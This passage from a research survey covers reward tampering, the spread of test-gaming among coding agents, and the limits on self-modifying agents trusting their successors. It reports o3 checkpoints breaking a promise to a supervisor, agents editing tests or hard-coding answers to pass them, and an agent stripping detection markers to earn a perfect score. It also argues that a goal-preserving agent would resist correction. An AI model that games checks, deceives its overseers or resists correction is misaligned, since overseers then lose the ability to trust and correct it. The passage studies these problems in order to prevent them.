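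To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

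| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership, so the late version usually followed the grader's preference over the one attributed to its developers. The gap on coding style also tended to grow during training. Other researchers had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to game tests. In a separate experiment, that version had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, differed much less from its original.

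This is evidence against the idea that reward only shapes habits, because the late o3's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. But it does not show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The measurement can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, and the test gave the model no way to seize its reward. The results also come from models without safety training, so they show what reinforcement learning can produce rather than how released models behave.

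### How gaming spreads among agents

Most of this research tests one model at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied groups of coding agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report it.

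Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, where each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Most of the difference was explained by one sentence telling agents that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

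When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats still showed later agents how to pass the test, and 34% of the agents that saw them in the record cheated.

When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test before the system had labeled the cheat, 20% cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

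Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater and no labels. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

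The models' weights stayed fixed, so reward could not train the agents, and they had no reward channel to seize. Vaid's definition of cheating includes editing the visible test file, which is closer to tampering than printing an expected answer is. But the behaviour that spread was a way to pass a test, helped by a sign that the system would accept it. This is already a practical problem for anyone building coding agents that learn from one another's attempts.

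### Goals about the state of the world

To keep an agent from pursuing its reward signal, designers could define its goal in terms of the world, as Hibbard proposed in 2012. His agent learns a model of its environment and makes decisions by applying a utility function to the states in that model, without using the reward signal.

Suppose a robot can clean ten rooms or tape a photograph of a clean room over its camera. If its utility depends on camera images, taping up the photograph is worth as much as cleaning all ten rooms and takes less work. If its utility depends on the modelled state of the rooms, the robot predicts that the rooms will stay dirty behind the photograph and gives that plan a value of 0. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant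 illusions and which a reward maximizer would enter but Hibbard's agent would not.

Designers still have to write the utility function. This is hard for a goal such as making people happy, and harder still if the agent's model is a neural network, because they may not know which part of it represents a clean room. They might mistakenly choose a part that represents the camera's view of a clean room, in which case a photograph would again produce high utility. Hibbard's approach removes the need to protect a reward signal, but requires designers to identify the right part of a learned model.

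A related remedy addresses changes to the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) analyzes reward tampering through diagrams that show what influences what in a decision. One solution, which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting that function, for the same reason that a Gödel machine cannot adopt a bogus utility function. The remedy does not protect the function's inputs, so a function that scores camera images would still give the photograph a high score.

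### Learning the goal from the reward

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. This change alone is not enough, because they prove that an unconstrained learner of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does. Suppose a chess robot assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts a certain position as a win and gives it 1, and one that gives it 0. With an accurate sensor, the position has an expected utility of 0.5. If the robot jams the sensor so that it always reads 1, the robot will treat the reading as proof of the first function and expect a utility of 1.

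Their remedy compares two predictions. One is the probability that the robot will see a given reward. The other is the probability that the unknown utility function really gives that value to the position. With an honest sensor, both probabilities are 0.5 for a reward of 1. With a jammed sensor, the first is 1 and the second is still 0.5. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree, so it can't jam the sensor. Under this rule, the value of an action becomes

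V(a) = Σ_s Σ_u B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

Here B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's current probability for utility function u. The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, which is an advantage over a set of prohibitions. But they need a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensor is accurate, and how to specify one reliably is an open question. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

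### When an agent can influence what it learns

Dewey remarked that a value learner cannot purposely shift the probability of a utility function. This is true if the agent's rule for interpreting evidence is consistent with its predictions about what it will see, because then no action changes the expected probability:

Σ_h P(h | a) P(U | h) = P(U)

Here h stands for the possible histories after action a. The equation fails if the rule misreads some of the evidence. Suppose the cleaning robot still gives vacuuming a probability of 0.6 and mopping 0.4, but can now mop twice as fast as it vacuums. After asking the owner, it has time to vacuum 9 rooms or mop 18, and it takes the owner's answer as proof.

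A neutral question gets an honest answer, so asking it is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 18 = 12.6. But the owner is suggestible and says yes 90% of the time to "You'd like them mopped, wouldn't you?" The robot values that question at 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.1, so it asks that one instead. The expected probability of mopping rises from 0.4 to 0.9, although the owner's wishes haven't changed.

With a correct rule, the robot no longer has an incentive to ask the leading question. Suppose everyone who wants mopping says yes to it. A yes then raises the probability of mopping from 0.4 to only 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and a no lowers it to 0, so the average over the two answers is still 0.4. The leading question is now worth only 8.1, so the robot asks the neutral one.

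Keeping the average fixed is still not enough. Suppose the robot can forge the owner's answer immediately, choosing at random to write "vacuum" with 60% probability or "mop" with 40%. If the forgery counts as an answer under its rule, the expected probabilities don't change. But the robot saves the time it would have spent asking, so it can vacuum 10 rooms or mop 20. Forging is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, more than the 12.6 for asking, even though the forged answer doesn't depend on the owner.

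In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues studied learning processes with both faults. A stronger condition rules out the coin. The answer must depend on facts that the agent's actions can't change, such as what the owner wanted before the robot arrived. This condition is easy to state for a robot with one owner, but much harder for an assistant whose advice gradually changes what its users want.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

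For trained models, the decisive experiment would make a model choose between completing a task without reward and receiving reward without completing the task. Researchers could test versions of the model saved throughout reinforcement learning, in a sealed environment where it can actually alter its reward. They would have to exclude examples of tampering from the reinforcement learning. They would also have to give the model its beliefs about the reward channel through training documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, so that it is less likely to recognize a test. If later versions chose the reward more often across many kinds of tasks, Turner's prediction would be wrong. If they kept completing the task while exploiting faulty tests, gaming and tampering would be separate problems that need different remedies.

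A negative result would be less conclusive, because Cohen expects a capable agent to wait until it can't be stopped. Researchers could partly address this by varying the model's estimate of the chance that people will notice. For agents that choose by a reward formula, the open mathematical question is whether some prior makes a general agent favor the intended source of its reward strongly enough that it never tests the alternative, without making it too dogmatic to learn.

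## Can a self-modifying agent know that its successor is better?

An agent that can rewrite itself may pass a mistake on to every later version, so it has to judge how a new version will behave before adopting it. A Gödel machine does this by proof, and the self-improving coding agents do it by testing. Both methods need a standard for what counts as better, and a rewrite can change that standard too.

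### Three ways to value a new goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents whose actions have two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the agent's own policy or utility function for the next step. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives everything a 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

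- **A hedonistic agent** judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- **An ignorant agent** judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- **A realistic agent** also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that its modified successor will choose the actions.

Suppose a robot earns a utility of 0.5 per step by cleaning, and γ is 0.9. It can switch to a function that always gives 1, after which it has no reason to clean and stops. If it still cleans during the step in which it switches, the three agents value its options as follows:

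| Agent | Keep the utility function | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant function is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in situations that actually arise. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave a similar result for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain, and the newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

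A realistic agent protects its goal even if the goal is wrong, so it will resist designers who try to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent will want to stop learning what people prefer if that learning changes its utility function. It may also remove its own random exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

An agent can keep its goal while making itself less intelligent. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring considered an environment that offers an agent maximum reward forever if it turns itself into a simpleton. A reward maximizer should accept if it believes the offer, because its present utility function favors the change. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) cites their work as an early analysis of how self-modifying agents can go wrong, including by ending their own existence.

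### When the agent reasons imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each rewrite will do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak examined four kinds of imperfection in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2021). If an agent has slightly wrong values, an inaccurate model of its environment or the wrong discount factor, the resulting harm doesn't grow over time. But if it sometimes chooses slightly worse actions than the best available, self-modification can make the harm grow exponentially.

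Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 10 in total when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and it accepts any option within 0.1 of the best. It may adopt a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and does nothing afterwards, because the lost reward is worth only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, when it makes the choice. A robot that couldn't rewrite itself would face the choice again at step 44. It would keep working, because stopping would then lose the full 10.

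Every real agent optimizes imperfectly, so this result is more relevant in practice than the theorem about perfect optimizers. It shows that self-modification can cause severe harm, but not that it usually does.

### Löb's theorem

An agent could avoid bad successors by requiring a proof that each rewrite is good, but a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what it can prove about a successor that reasons as it does.

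Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, such as the standard axioms of set theory. Write □P for "T proves P". Anyone who trusts T believes that □P → P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem concerns whether T can prove this about itself:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "If T proves P, then P" for a statement P only if T already proves P. The argument uses a self-referential statement, L, which is equivalent to "If T proves L, then P."

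1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does, by checking the proof. L and □L together imply P, so T proves P.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P. It therefore proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By checking that proof, it also proves □L.
5. From □L → P and □L, T proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

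### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to agents that build very similar successors, which they compared to a repeating pattern of tiles. The difficulty such agents face is now called the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares describe it using an agent with a safe default action. An untrusted component can suggest a different action, but the agent takes it only if the suggestion comes with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the default. Suppose such an agent is a robot that is considering moving its program, unchanged, to a faster processor. It can prove that its successor will always take either the default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. The goal is to conclude from this that the successor will never do worse than the default.

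That conclusion also requires the premise that if T proves an action is at least as good as the default, then it is. The robot needs this premise for every possible action, because it doesn't know which ones its successor will choose. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the premise for every action only if it also proves that every action is at least as good as the default, including driving down the stairs. If T proves only true statements, it can't prove that, so the robot stays on the slow processor.

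If the robot can work out each of its successor's choices in advance, it can avoid the problem by proving directly that each one is good. But a robot that could predict every choice of a smarter successor would already be as smart. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces work by Fallenstein and Soares, who call reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge.

Adding the missing trust to T as an axiom makes T prove falsehoods. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that wants somebody to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again with the same program. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is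 the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the argument, so it presses the button.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is for each successor to use a slightly weaker system. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, however, the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

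Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only true statements, in which each system trusts the next. An agent can then keep rewriting itself indefinitely, but the trust covers only claims that something holds at every time step and that a program can check step by step, such as "The robot has not fallen down the stairs by step n." Claims about discounted utility can also qualify if a program can calculate the utility, because later steps can add only a limited amount. "Somebody will eventually press the button" does not qualify, because no finite record could disprove it.

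Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities. As Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013, Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility by choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. These agents have no reason to modify themselves if the environment responds only to what they do, not to how their programs work, and if each agent has no trouble coordinating with itself.

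The second assumption excludes cases like this one. An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice and presses again. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, red looks better each time. It would therefore gain by rewriting itself to press green twice. Demski and colleagues admit that an agent that trusts itself under this assumption relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then explore more limited assumptions.

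Using probabilities does not automatically prevent the procrastination paradox either. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the paradox arises in almost the same form in an earlier probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues.

Critics doubt that any of this matters for real AI systems, which don't choose actions by proving theorems. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher replied that the systems MIRI has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. The obstacle applies only to agents that act only on proof, so for other agents it is at most an analogy. The procrastination paradox is more general, because it requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning too much.

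### Where Schmidhuber and his critics disagree

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine needs only one proof to cover all later changes, because its target theorem compares total utility over the rest of the machine's life. Fallenstein and Soares don't dispute what that theorem would mean, but they argue that the machine can't prove it if the successor is another Gödel machine with the same axioms. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem covers rewrites that the machine has found a proof for, and Löb's theorem limits which proofs exist. The two theorems are compatible, so the disagreement is about how many useful rewrites the machine can prove to be worth making.

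Fallenstein and Soares also find a problem with estimating the value of continuing. To prove that switching is strictly better, the machine has to put an upper limit on how well it would do by continuing. But continuing means running a proof checker whose axioms the machine can't prove consistent. If the axioms were inconsistent, the checker might accept any rewrite, so the machine can't rule out that it would, by luck, accept the best one possible.

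The same reasoning casts doubt on one of Schmidhuber's supposedly easy proofs, that the machine would benefit from making its proof searcher twice as fast. The faster searcher would find the same rewrites sooner, but this helps only if those rewrites are good. The machine can't prove in general that the rewrites it can justify from its own axioms are good.

Some rewrites avoid both problems. Suppose a machine with 1,000 hours left earns 1 unit of reward per hour, and its axioms imply that nothing can earn more than 3 per hour. It finds a fixed program, without a proof searcher, that earns 3 per hour. Switching now earns 3,000. If the next chance to switch is an hour away, waiting earns at most 1 + 999 × 3 = 2,998, whatever the searcher might find. The machine can prove that switching now is better without relying on any future proof. A Gödel machine can therefore justify a final, predictable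 rewrite more easily than the open-ended self-improvement it was meant for.

### Whether better theorem provers make Gödel machines practical

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If AI can find proofs that long, proof search is probably no longer the main barrier to building a Gödel machine.

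But this progress does not supply the axioms. Mathematicians agree on the axioms of number theory, but nobody can write down axioms that imply how a language model will respond to a new instruction or what its users will want next year. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improvement scheme that matches the Gödel machine's guarantee, though people have to supply its axioms and utility function.

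A stronger prover can't avoid Löb's theorem either, because the missing proofs do not exist. MIRI's *New paper* describes how Fallenstein and Kumar studied self-trust in HOL, a logic that working proof assistants use, and needed an extra axiom to construct a model of HOL within HOL.

Provers could still help with a narrower class of rewrites. An agent could replace a slow subroutine with a faster one once it had proved that both always return the same output. That proof needs axioms about the programming language but none about the outside world, and the rewrite does not change the agent's goal.

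### What a higher test score shows

Other rewrites need tests. A higher benchmark score shows only that the successor did better on those tasks, under that scoring method, on that occasion. The gain may be luck, especially if the system tries many rewrites and keeps the best. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, so that it averages 30. If it makes 20 rewrites that have no effect and tests each one, the best will typically solve about 37, an apparent gain of about 12 percentage points. Testing that rewrite again on new tasks would usually expose the mistake.

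A score can also rise because the agent has found a way to satisfy the test without doing the task. This happened in a Darwin Gödel Machine experiment that aimed to stop agents from inventing records of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented records. Reading the agent's changes revealed what it had done. New tasks would not expose this kind of gaming if they were scored by the same method.

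A higher score also does not show that the successor will produce better successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by judging an agent partly on its descendants, but it can do this only after they exist.

### Accepting rewrites at a known risk

Statistical methods can limit the chance of accepting a rewrite that did well only by luck. Some of them treat testing as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each test task, bets part of the money that the new version will do better than the old one. If the new version is no better on average, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A system that accepts a rewrite only when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is no better on average. This limit holds even if the system checks after every task and stops early.

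A system that tests hundreds of rewrites will still make mistakes unless it also limits its total risk of error across all the tests. Wu and colleagues simulated this with a program that calculates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides them. One policy accepted every change that did better on eight sampled problems. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, each lasting 40 rounds, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

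Their remedy is to divide a fixed risk, δ, among all the tests. For example, the kth test can have an error probability of δ / (k(k + 1)). With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. However many tests are run, their error probabilities add up to at most 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted rewrite is a real improvement on the chosen measure. The guarantee requires each test to remain valid for the rewrite selected, which can be achieved, for example, by drawing new random samples after the selection. The method doesn't guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

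The price is a large number of tests. For a simple version of the method, this many tasks are enough:

n > (2 / μ²) × ( √ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β) )²

Here μ is the true improvement, α is the allowed error probability and β is the chance of missing the improvement. With β = 0.2, detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 2,000 tasks at the first test and 3,300 at the tenth. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 51,000 tasks at the first test. More efficient tests may need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its strongest candidates on only 200 tasks.

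*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) allows some errors so that more good rewrites are accepted. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted rewrites that lower performance by more than a chosen margin. Each acceptance makes the next test less strict, because one error among ten accepted rewrites is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also estimates how promising each rewrite is, so that the method can allow a higher chance of error when testing the more promising ones.

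Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on reading and programming benchmarks. When the system accepted any rewrite with a higher score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted rewrites were inferior, compared with 2.78% with TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the methods compared, at 24.84 percentage points.

TRUST reuses test tasks, which can make later rewrites look better than they are. It corrects for this by requiring more evidence from reused tasks, but the guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough. TRUST also allows each rewrite to lose a small amount of performance, and these losses can add up. If the permitted loss is one point, 20 accepted rewrites that each lose slightly less could lower performance by almost 20 points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of gradual decline in medical prediction models.

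Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of risk used so far out of the agent's reach. The agent can rewrite itself but not the part that decides whether to accept a rewrite, whereas a Gödel machine may replace its own proof checker. This protects the test from direct tampering but does not improve a poor test. If developers change what the test measures, they need a new argument that the guarantee still holds.

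### Choosing between proof and tests

Researchers could estimate how much improvement a proof requirement would rule out by collecting rewrites that had improved coding agents on new tasks, then trying to certify each one with the best available prover. If the certified rewrites accounted for most of the improvement, developers could demand proof and lose little. If most of it came from changes the prover couldn't certify, such as new instructions for the language model, developers would have to rely on tests. It would then be important to measure whether the tests' stated error rates hold over hundreds of rewrites, using a hidden evaluation that differs from the acceptance test and that the agents have had no chance to game.

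For agents that require proof, the open problem is to find a system that can approve an unlimited series of successors without weakening at each step, restricting the kinds of goals it can handle, or letting agents put off acting forever.
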